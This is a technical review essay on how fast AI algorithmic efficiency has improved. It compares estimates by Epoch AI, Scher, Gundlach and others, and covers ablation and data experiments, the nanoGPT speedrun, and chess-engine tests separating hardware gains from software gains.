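Comparing models released years apart avoids this problem. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many school and university subjects. One can estimate roughly how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b from how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's other models, excluding those trained to reason at length before answering.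 The result is progress of 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to between 32× and about 3,000× over five years. This estimate uses only one pair of models and one test, but a mistake in either compute figure would have little effect on the estimated yearly rate.

### The price of running a model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the shortage of training data by studying inference, the use of a model after training. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them between April 2024 and November 2025. Counting tokens matters because a newer model may cost less per token but write far longer answers. They then regressed the logarithm of this cost on the model's score and the date to estimate how quickly the cost of reaching a given score falls.

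For the best models, the price fell by 5× to 10× a year, partly because of lower profit margins and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can download and sell access to these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. Among these models, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell by 4.6× a year. Hardware for a given amount of computation became 30% cheaper each year, which leaves 4.6 × 0.7 = 3.2× a year for better algorithms (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×). The result for a set of competition mathematics problems was almost the same, at 3.3×.

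These estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. This suits a measure of the best available models, but it leaves out later models that were no improvement. With all open-weight models included, the figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.85×, which would mean that algorithms made a given score slightly more expensive, though the interval runs from 0.43× to 1.7×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed or other abilities.

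The 3× figure also measures progress in inference rather than training. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, while the compute needed to generate each token depends mainly on N. If a network with a third of the parameters can match an older one after training on the same amount of text, both fall 3-fold. If it also needs only a third of the text, training compute falls 9-fold. If the developer instead trains it on three times as much text, training compute doesn't fall. An inference estimate of 3× a year is therefore compatible with faster or slower progress in training.

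### The estimates side by side

Anson Ho, who led both the Rosetta Stone work and the earlier 8-month estimate, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess, including post-training, was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He admits the evidence is poor but doubts that different methods would all point to rapid progress by coincidence. The methods are not fully independent, though, because Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI, where most of the Rosetta Stone team worked. People inside the laboratories have better data but publish little of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

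*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four earlier estimates into a rate of about 2.5× a year. It relies mainly on the inference estimate from *The Price of Progress* because its subject is the cost of running AI researchers. The other three estimates cover periods that ended by 2023, and one of them counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, which come to 1.09× a year. The lower combined rate is therefore not evidence that progress has slowed.

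| Estimate | Data | Method | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main | Models from 2023 on; slope from 12 LLaMA models | Formula | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| Same, one slope for all | All models with known compute | Formula | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× (95%) |
| Same, date included | Models with known compute | Regression | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
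| Same, bands of ability | 6 to 12 models per band | Lines | 10× | 2× to 400× across bands |
| Scher, measured | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Lines | 16× median, 57× weighted | 2× to 30,000× across thresholds |
| Scher, overall view | The above and earlier studies | Judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | METR time horizons | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Open-weight model prices, 2024 to 2025 | Regression, inference only | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%) |
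| Ho for Epoch AI | Published estimates | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates | Pooling | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

The last column mixes statistical intervals, personal judgements and simple ranges of results, so a narrower entry is not necessarily a more reliable one.

### Missing compute figures and unequal laboratories

The most basic difficulty is that the leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, so important models without a reliable figure drop out of the analysis. OpenAI's o1, for example, reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and may have used less compute. If a good estimate for o1 existed, Grok 3 might not appear on Scher's lines, and the 45-point line would start lower and fall less steeply.

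Errors in the known figures matter too, especially for the line method, because it selects the models that seem to have used the least compute. A model whose compute is underestimated by a factor of ten is likely to set the line, while one whose compute is overestimated by the same factor usually has no effect on it, unless that model was the first to reach the threshold. Scher found that early versions of his analysis gave rates such as 200× a year because of a couple of wrong entries, which he then corrected. He also removed one model at a time and redrew each line. For the 40-point threshold, which normally gives 16.5× a year, the results ran from about 9× to about 17,000×. He points out that even the low results were mostly well above 3×, but the test gives little reason to trust any single line.

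The 8-month estimate also ignored differences in software quality between laboratories. Parker Whitfill showed that this can bias the result in either direction. If companies with few chips work hardest on efficiency, their models will do nearly as well as models released in the same year that used far more compute. Compute will then seem to matter less than it does, and some of the gains from larger training runs will be counted as progress over time. According to Epoch AI, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the published one, which would reduce a yearly gain of 3× to 3^(1/9), or about 1.13×. This is the largest downward correction anyone has proposed, but it is an upper bound, and nobody has shown that the actual bias is that large.

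The Rosetta Stone formula gives each model its own b, so it doesn't assume that all laboratories are equal. But its trend still connects models from different companies, so a change in which company holds the record can look like an improvement in methods.

### What the compute count leaves out

Most estimates compare scores achieved after post-training with compute figures that cover only pre-training. The more compute post-training used, the more this distorts the estimates. Scher believes post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of his models, so omitting it would hardly matter for them, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. If a newer model used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, its true total would be twice the recorded figure. Over a two-year comparison, that would inflate the estimated yearly gain by a factor of about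 1.4.

Post-training may save much more compute than it uses. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained about 10× in compute efficiency on science and mathematics tests. Spread over two years, one such gain is equivalent to 3.2× a year. Multiplied by pre-training progress of 3× a year, that would make almost 10× a year, so Ho's guess need not conflict with the older estimate.

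However, a reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40× a year. But the newer model had a similar price per token and used many more tokens, so it cost more to run. Some of its advantage probably came from using more inference compute in place of training compute, but not all of it could have, since the two models also performed about equally well before post-training.

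Distillation also leaves some compute uncounted, because the count omits the compute used to train the teacher model. Excluding distilled models therefore makes sense for measuring frontier progress, but not for measuring catch-up. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated 6× a year without the models they knew to be distilled and 5× with them, so the choice makes little difference in this dataset. But this is a weak test, because companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so some of the remaining models may also have learned from larger ones.

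### Training for the test

Developers can also raise a model's benchmark scores more than its usefulness, by training on similar questions or choosing which results to publish, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this effect by estimating each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks on which large developers had reported results and once from benchmarks they had ignored. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. With their average k, that gap equals a factor of about 2 in compute. If the whole gap had built up over two years, correcting for it would reduce a rate of 6× a year to just over 4×.

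The difference was not statistically significant, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large. But the test can't detect a bias that affects both groups, such as a general focus on tasks that are easy to score. The choice of benchmarks can also favour newer models more innocently. The index Scher used gives considerable weight to using software tools over many steps, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023.

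### Catching up with whom?

Even with perfect data, the line method would measure catch-up progress, which looks faster when the first model to reach a threshold used more compute than it needed. In a comment on Scher's post, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so catching up with them was easier than catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

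When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the weighted figure fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that the models had not driven the result, but he still considered the method unreliable. Scher and Shah disagreed less than their exchange suggested. Both made forecasts using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the baseline, which reached 65.9 points in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher expected that a year later some model would reach 65 points with about 20 times less compute, and Shah expected about 13 times less. Shah agreed that 3× a year was too low, but he added that such forecasts overstate what he would count as catch-up progress, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests and to use more compute when answering.

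Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that, with training compute held fixed, frontier progress is about 0.3 units of ability a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), out of a total rise of 0.55. Directly comparing models that used similar amounts of compute gave a median of about 0.4. The frontier rate is less sensitive to the uncertain slope k than the catch-up rate is. Changing from the LLaMA 2 slope to the LLaMA 3.1 slope raises the frontier rate from 0.26 to 0.40 units a year and the catch-up rate from 4× to 20×. Much of the disagreement over the speed of progress therefore comes from converting gains in ability into compute savings.

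## Which changes produced the gains?

An annual rate of progress doesn't show which changes produced it. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, compares two language models released almost six years apart, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs don't look all that different. The two main explanations are that a few algorithmic changes became more valuable as training runs grew, and that most of the gain came from better data.

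### Taking a model apart

To find out how much a component contributes, researchers run an ablation. They remove the component or put back an older version, train the model again and measure how much worse it does. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT ran ablations on language models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to account for a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a figure they took from the 8-month halving time of Ho and colleagues. (The 22,000 really covers nine years. Eleven years of halving every 8 months would give about 93,000, so their target is too low.)

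They tested a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. For each component, they compared how much compute the older and newer versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every variant could achieve.

| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms the signal inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
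| Cosine schedule | Sets how the learning rate falls during training | under 1.05× |
| Normalisation before each layer, not after | Keeps the numbers in the network within a steady range | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Adapts the step size for each parameter | 1.87× (1.67× in the latest version) |

The MIT team found that papers introducing a method reported significantly higher gains from it than later papers that included it only for comparison.

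The gains also don't multiply. The team put back the older versions of everything in the table except the optimiser, and efficiency fell 1.3-fold, whereas multiplying the separate results would give a 3.4-fold loss. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the swap exaggerates the modern engine's contribution.

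They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the kind of recurrent network that was standard for language before 2017. At a loss of 5.3, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. That figure includes the gains from the component changes, so the total efficiency gain from everything the team tested was less than 10×.

The team relied on other people's measurements for changes that are hard to test on tiny models. A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic by sending each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The team estimated this gain at 2× or less. A poor method of splitting text into tokens can add 68% to the compute needed for training. They estimated that all the changes outside their own experiments add less than another 10×, for a total under 100×, far below 22,000×.

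### Gains that grow with compute

Ablations on one small model can't detect gains that depend on model size. To look for such gains, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and compared their scaling laws. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so its advantage roughly quadrupled as compute grew thirtyfold.

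If the gain is a power of compute, C^γ, these two points determine the exponent:

γ = ln(26 / 6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42

Extending the same line to 10^23 FLOP gives

26 × (10^23 / (3 × 10^16))^0.42 ≈ 14,000

The Transformer's advantage would therefore grow more than 500-fold between 3 × 10^16 and 10^23 FLOP even if no one improved the Transformer. The paper's own extrapolation, which goes to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and allows for mixture of experts, gives 21,400×.

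The advantage grows because the Transformer's curve is steeper. In the latest version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the fitted curves for loss above a floor of 1.9 are

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Increasing compute tenfold cuts the Transformer's excess loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. A Transformer with the older components has an exponent of 0.089, which makes its curve almost parallel to the modern Transformer's, so the team treats the later changes as improving performance by about the same factor at every scale.

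Because the curves differ in steepness, the size of the gain depends on which model's compute budget is the starting point. By these fits, an LSTM would need about 8,000 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP, but a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10^23 FLOP using about 1/650 of the compute.

The choice of older method matters just as much. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency gain over an LSTM appears to grow by about 63% a year, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×.

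### Balancing size and data

A second change, a better division of compute between network size and training text, also becomes more valuable with scale. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute (C) into the network, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 corrected this and recommended increasing both at about the same rate. According to the MIT team, the earlier advice was wrong because Kaplan and colleagues used small models, left out some parameters and kept the warm-up at the start of training the same length for every model size.

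With 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a network of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula, with its published constants, gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The larger network has far too little text for its size, so by the same formula, a network with Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens could match its loss with about 7-fold less compute. The reduction is only about 1.8-fold at 10^21 FLOP and 1.2-fold at 10^20.

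This may explain why nobody corrected the mistake for two years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the error made little difference until training runs became huge, and that finding it required a series of expensive runs. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Ho and colleagues had estimated a much smaller gain from the correction, 1.6× even for the very large PaLM.

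The first version of the MIT paper attributes 91% of the gain up to 2025 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. That share is measured on a log scale because gains multiply. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 846×, the correction nearly 10×, and everything else combined less than 3×.

Even this may understate how much depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts also grows with compute. Their estimates differ, at 7× for 10^22 FLOP and 20× for 10^20, but both are well above the constant 2× that the MIT team assumed.

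### A very long extrapolation

The main weakness of this explanation is that it extrapolates at least five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The largest run used about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI puts the largest LSTM runs below 10^17. Even the 26× figure depends partly on a fitted line, since the published curves imply that an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the loss in that comparison.

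The models also predicted text poorly. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, and a loss of 4.4, the target for the 26× comparison, is a perplexity of about 80. Nobody knows whether the curves keep the same slopes at the lower losses that large models reach. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap, as the team acknowledges. Many groups spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and few people have tried to do the same for LSTMs.

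Changes between versions of the paper show how sensitive the result is.

| Quantity | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| The same at a loss of 4.4 | 26× | 29× |
| Total gain, 2012 to 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Implied gain per year | 2.2× | 2.1× |
| Share from the Transformer and Chinchilla | 89% | 88% |

The gaps at small scale grew slightly, while the extrapolated total fell by half. The ICML 2026 abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* still gives 6,930×. In the latest version, the Transformer contributes 352× by 2023 and the Chinchilla correction 3.7×. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

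So the experiments don't establish that the total is close to 22,000×, and the near agreement in the first version was partly luck. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is better supported. The team cites a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol that also found a steeper curve for Transformers. However, a 2022 comparison of translation-style architectures, including a hybrid with an LSTM, found little difference in how performance scaled with data.

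### Better data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, by the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge, gives the rival explanation that most of the gains came from better training data. By his account, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3 have practically identical architectures and training methods, but Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic (AI-written) text, with mathematics, code and questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge expects Llama 2 to be better on knowledge that nobody measures, such as the contents of obscure forum posts from 2008.

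Spending on training data is consistent with his account. Surge AI and Scale AI, which sell such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, and he believes much of it came from large AI laboratories. This spending shows that the laboratories think better data are worth buying, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data save.

Distillation can save a lot of training compute. DistilBERT, a small model distilled from BERT, took about 33 times less compute to train than BERT did. It has 40% fewer parameters, which accounts for a factor of only 1.7, so most of the saving came from needing less training. Ho thinks several gains like this could explain much of the measured progress in software. He isn't sure, though, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress.

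Millidge proposed settling the question by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the data ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different text collections aren't comparable.

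At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, which again overstates the combined gain. Changing both together gave only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57× a year. Data still clearly contributed more than recipes at this scale and on these benchmarks.

This result may not hold for larger models. Patel and Han think small networks benefit especially from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. A large network can absorb more of it, and strict filtering might leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute increased, until unfiltered text worked best. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements to models made larger training runs possible, for example by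 keeping them stable, and a test on small models doesn't measure that benefit. They also didn't test synthetic text, which Millidge considers very important.

The data experiment and the MIT experiments also measured different things. The MIT team trained every model on the same text and compared losses, so better data could not affect the result. Patel and Han measured benchmark scores, which improve when the training text resembles the questions. A co-author of the MIT paper told readers of Millidge's post that the team doesn't claim that data explain the rest of the 22,000×, or that its results account for broader improvements in ability. The MIT results are therefore better evidence about next-token prediction, and the case for data is strongest for benchmarks.

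Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) also separates the effect of better text from the effect of fresh text. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the largest GPT-2 model on one benchmark using fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text, where the original had used an estimated 100 billion. Some of this 3- to 4-fold reduction came from having fresh text, since GPT-2 had gone over the same text about ten times. Gundlach suspects that quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, was worth 2 to 4×.

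### Byrnes's accounting

Byrnes, who warns that he has never trained a language model, tries to fit all these sources together. He divides progress into five categories.

| Category | Examples | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimiser | Under 10× from 2018 to 2026, beyond the Transformer and its correct scaling |
| Longer context | Attention methods that need less memory | Important, no figure |
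| Optimisation for particular machines | Faster programs, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written text, distillation | Important, no general figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

Byrnes estimates gains from the core algorithm at about 30% a year. He allows 2 to 3× for mixture of experts, up to 1.5× for five smaller changes, most of them in the ablation table above, and 2× for everything the MIT team left out. He accepts that team's explanation for the faster historical estimates, which is that developers gained more from the Transformer as they scaled it up.

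Gains from machine-specific optimisation are limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. They are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their maximum speed, buys more, and finds that communication between them lowers this to 40%. If its engineers get it back to 60%, they might call that a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms. But anyone who calculates the company's compute from its number of chips and the usual 60% has already counted that gain. Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting inflates Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year.

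As a check, Byrnes uses Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a fall of about 600-fold. Byrnes's suggested breakdown is

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimisation) × 8 (data) = 600

Only the total and the hardware figure have independent support. He chose the other factors to be plausible and to fit the total, so the calculation shows only that his account is possible. If the split is roughly correct, algorithms and data together reduced the FLOP required by a factor of 40, or about 1.7× a year.

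### Progress without much more compute

Ho noted in 2026 that AI models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The scale-dependent gains measured so far can't explain this. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows only when developers use more compute.

A scale-dependent method could still produce such a rise if developers introduced it when their models were already large enough to benefit. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be an example. A model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before training can reinforce the successful attempts, and Forethought cites signs that the technique works poorly or not at all below a certain size. It would probably have helped GPT-2 little, but it could immediately improve a model as large as GPT-4. Ho's observation therefore counts against the idea that recent progress came only from scaling up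 old inventions, but it doesn't show that scale has stopped mattering.

Better data explains the rise more directly, since it can improve a model without increasing the model's size or the amount of training text. Ho thinks this explanation is more likely. But data is hard to separate from the new training methods, because reinforcement learning also needs problems and simulated tasks, and companies pay for these out of the same data budgets.

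In Byrnes's scheme, a 30% yearly improvement in the core algorithm would be too slow to explain much of the rise, which leaves data and new kinds of training to explain the rest. He gives no figure for either, so almost any rate of recent progress would fit his account. The observation is also less certain than it sounds, because public compute figures mostly leave out post-training, and much of the extra compute may have gone there.

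### The nanoGPT speedrun

Most of this evidence comes from reconstructing the past, but the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, records improvements as people make them. Contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text holds the record. The model can use at most about 124 million parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The contest started from Karpathy's reproduction of that model.

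METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Wang (2026) reported in June that Recursive SI had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, in what he called "AI-for-AI work".

Gundlach asked Anthropic's Claude to assign each record to the type of change that best described it, then checked some of the answers. Architecture changes contributed the most. This category included any change to the network's design, such as extra connections between layers. The method is rough because many records combined several changes, and Claude had to choose one category for each record.

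He also had AI models estimate the FLOP behind each record. Almost all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 came from running them faster. This suggests that counting FLOP captures most of the gains. But the starting program was already highly optimised, so little room remained for faster execution. When Gundlach compared the largest GPT-2 with Karpathy's 2024 reproduction and removed the effects of cheaper hardware and fewer FLOP, a gain of roughly 2× remained, with a large margin of error.

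Faster execution may also matter more now that the runs are so short. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) lists 16 changes with rough estimates of the seconds each saved. The ten changes to the learning method saved about 19 seconds in total, and the six engineering changes saved about 9. No single change saved more than 4 seconds, so the gain came from many small improvements rather than one large discovery.

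In all, contestants cut the compute required by a factor of roughly 30. Because they began with a design from 2019 and could add anything discovered later, Gundlach treats this as progress from 2019 to 2026 and calculates a rate of 1.6× a year. Extrapolating the MIT results to about 10^18 FLOP gives almost the same rate for 2012 to 2023. But for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the MIT results imply a total gain of 2.85×, while the contest's average rate implies 6.8×.

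This difference casts doubt on the claim that everything except the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction contributed little. The MIT team found that its four component changes together saved a factor of 1.3, but contestants saved a factor of 30 without changing the data or moving to a larger model. Gundlach thinks the MIT study likely missed some improvements. He also suspects that some of the contest's gains come from tricks that work only for this model and target. Keller Jordan, who started the contest, has said that some of them are unlikely to work at larger scales.

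Some evidence suggests that the gains carry over to larger models. The contest also has a track for a model of about 350 million parameters, where most of the progress came from methods transferred from the smaller model. Improvements were similar, though slightly smaller, in a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But leading models are far larger than that, and METR notes that what matters above 100 billion parameters is probably very different.

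The contest is good evidence that many modest changes can add up, because every record comes with its code and training time. It can't show how many ideas failed, since only successful entries become records. It also can't measure gains from post-training or from better data, since the rules hold the data fixed. Its low cost also allows searches that nobody could afford at full scale. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 training runs on a version of the contest that mainly limited changes to the optimiser and its settings. The best result cut training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%.

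## How much software progress is adaptation to bigger computers?

Some new software is better than the old on any computer, and some is better only on the larger machines it was written for. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, which suggests that language models have benefited from scale-dependent changes, but the question is older than language models. The distinction matters for forecasting because if computers stopped getting bigger, the gains from adapting to them would run out, but researchers could still look for methods that help at any scale.

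AI Impacts, a group that studies how to forecast AI, raised this question in a list of projects titled *Research topic: Hardware, software and AI*. The group wanted to know whether more hardware can make up for worse software, and whether better hardware encourages better software. It proposed giving a modern researcher a problem from the 1980s and only 1980s hardware, and giving a modern computer to someone with a 1980s understanding of neural networks. It guessed that each project would take about 2,000 hours.

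In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested chess engines as a cheaper way to study this question. Chess programs have a long history and a consistent measure of performance, and many of the old ones still run.

### The swap test

The idea is to run an old and a new program on both an old and a new computer.

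| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | Starting point | Gain from the computer alone |
| New program | Gain from software that helps even on a small machine | Gain from both, including any adaptation |

Christiano proposed using compute to measure the difference between old and new programs, in two matches. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its own time, and the new program gets less and less compute until it can only just win. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the old program gets as much compute as it needs to win. In his made-up example, the new program wins the first match with 1% of the old hardware's compute, and the old program needs 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute to win the second. The new software would then be 100 times as efficient in the first match and 10,000 times as efficient in the second, and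 Christiano would attribute the difference to adaptation to bigger computers.

He noted that the first match can understate progress, because programmers mostly stop working on small machines once large ones are available. For machine learning, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* found little reliable experimental evidence on how much the two answers differ.

### A modern chess program on an old computer

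Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had already run part of this experiment. Chess strength is measured in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above, about 91%.

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke tested Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016. It was rated 3302 when it could examine about 17.5 million positions per move. He had it play a copy of itself with half the thinking time, and repeated this until he had halved the compute 12 times.

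| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Points lost in the last 16-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

Hippke then used published speed tests to work out when home computers could examine that many positions. Stockfish 8 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, on a home computer from about 1997. The chess programs of the time did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so modern software would have reached it roughly ten years earlier. IBM needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, to beat Kasparov in 1997.

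In an earlier post, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke concluded that a desktop computer from 1994 would have been enough. The later date is more reliable because he based it on Stockfish's own speed on old processors instead of a general measure of processor speed. Both experiments probably understate what modern programmers could do with an old computer, since he ran Stockfish almost unchanged and thought that adapting it to the older hardware might gain another factor of a few. But he also gave it more memory than a very old machine would have had.

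Christiano used Hippke's graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995. By his reading, modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute than Fritz used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over 1,000. Software therefore contributed fewer than six doublings and hardware more than ten. If the goal is instead to match the programs of 2015, software looks far more important, because no practical amount of hardware would bring Fritz up to that level.

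### An old program on a modern computer

Hippke tried the reverse experiment in July 2021. The 1990s versions of Fritz don't support the interface modern chess programs use, so he chose Rebel 6, another strong program from that period. He rented a modern server and had Rebel play Stockfish 13 with equal compute. Stockfish won 1,893 games, and the other 18 were draws.

From these results, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 13 was 941 points stronger than Rebel, give or take 63. Stockfish was rated 3630 at this speed, which puts Rebel at 2689. Rebel had been rated 2415 on a 1994 Pentium, so about 200 times as much compute had added only 274 points. The total gap between Rebel on the old computer and Stockfish on the new one was 1215 points. Hippke therefore attributed 23% of the progress to hardware and 77% to software.

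Over a shorter period, the split was more even. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor became about 8 times faster over those years, which added 189 points to Stockfish 3's rating. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a rating list that includes many programs. But it is only 30% of the 631-point gap measured by the Stockfish developers, who test each version against earlier ones. Matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate improvement, so the losses in the table above may be exaggerated too, because Stockfish 8 was playing copies of itself.

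Hippke also reversed the match between the two Stockfish versions and found that Stockfish 13 could equal Stockfish 3 with about 27 times less compute. The ratios in the two directions, 32 and 27, are close, so little of the newer version's improvement seems to come from adaptation to bigger computers. This evidence is weak because the reverse match had only ten games, and because he tested only fast games, which means the two comparisons may not have covered a wide range of compute.

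### Why the shares keep changing

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, and each further move multiplies the number of positions, so doubling the compute lets it look only slightly further. Looking further ahead also seems to win fewer additional games once a program plays well. In Hippke's runs of Stockfish 8, doubling the compute added 335 Elo points at the bottom of the range and only 14 at the top.

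The point at which returns to extra computing shrink depends partly on the program. Players of computer chess often quote 70 points per doubling as a rule of thumb. Stockfish 8 gained less than that from around 1 million positions per move, while Houdini 3, a rival program, did so only above 4 million. Stockfish's developers test most changes in very fast games, because they need thousands of games to detect a small improvement. Hippke doubted that anyone was trying to improve play below a few million positions per move.

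A simple formula shows how shrinking returns affect the split between hardware and software. Let R be a program's rating in some convenient unit, C its compute and s the quality of its software:

R = ln(ln C) + s

Suppose that compute grows exponentially, so that ln C = t, where t is time, and that s rises by 1 per unit of time. The rating then improves at the rate

dR/dt = 1/t + 1

The 1/t comes from hardware and the 1 from software. Hardware contributes more before t = 1 and software contributes more afterwards, even though both improve at a constant rate. A percentage split for one period of chess history therefore can't be carried over to another. In Hippke's own curves, hardware accounted for about half of the progress over 10 years and about 22% over 25.

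The order of the swap also matters. Hippke got his 23% by giving Rebel the faster computer first and attributing the rest of the gain to software. If he had changed the software first, hardware's share would probably have been larger, because Stockfish benefits more from faster hardware. Stockfish 8 lost 500 points when he cut its compute 256-fold, while Rebel gained 274 from an increase of about 200-fold.

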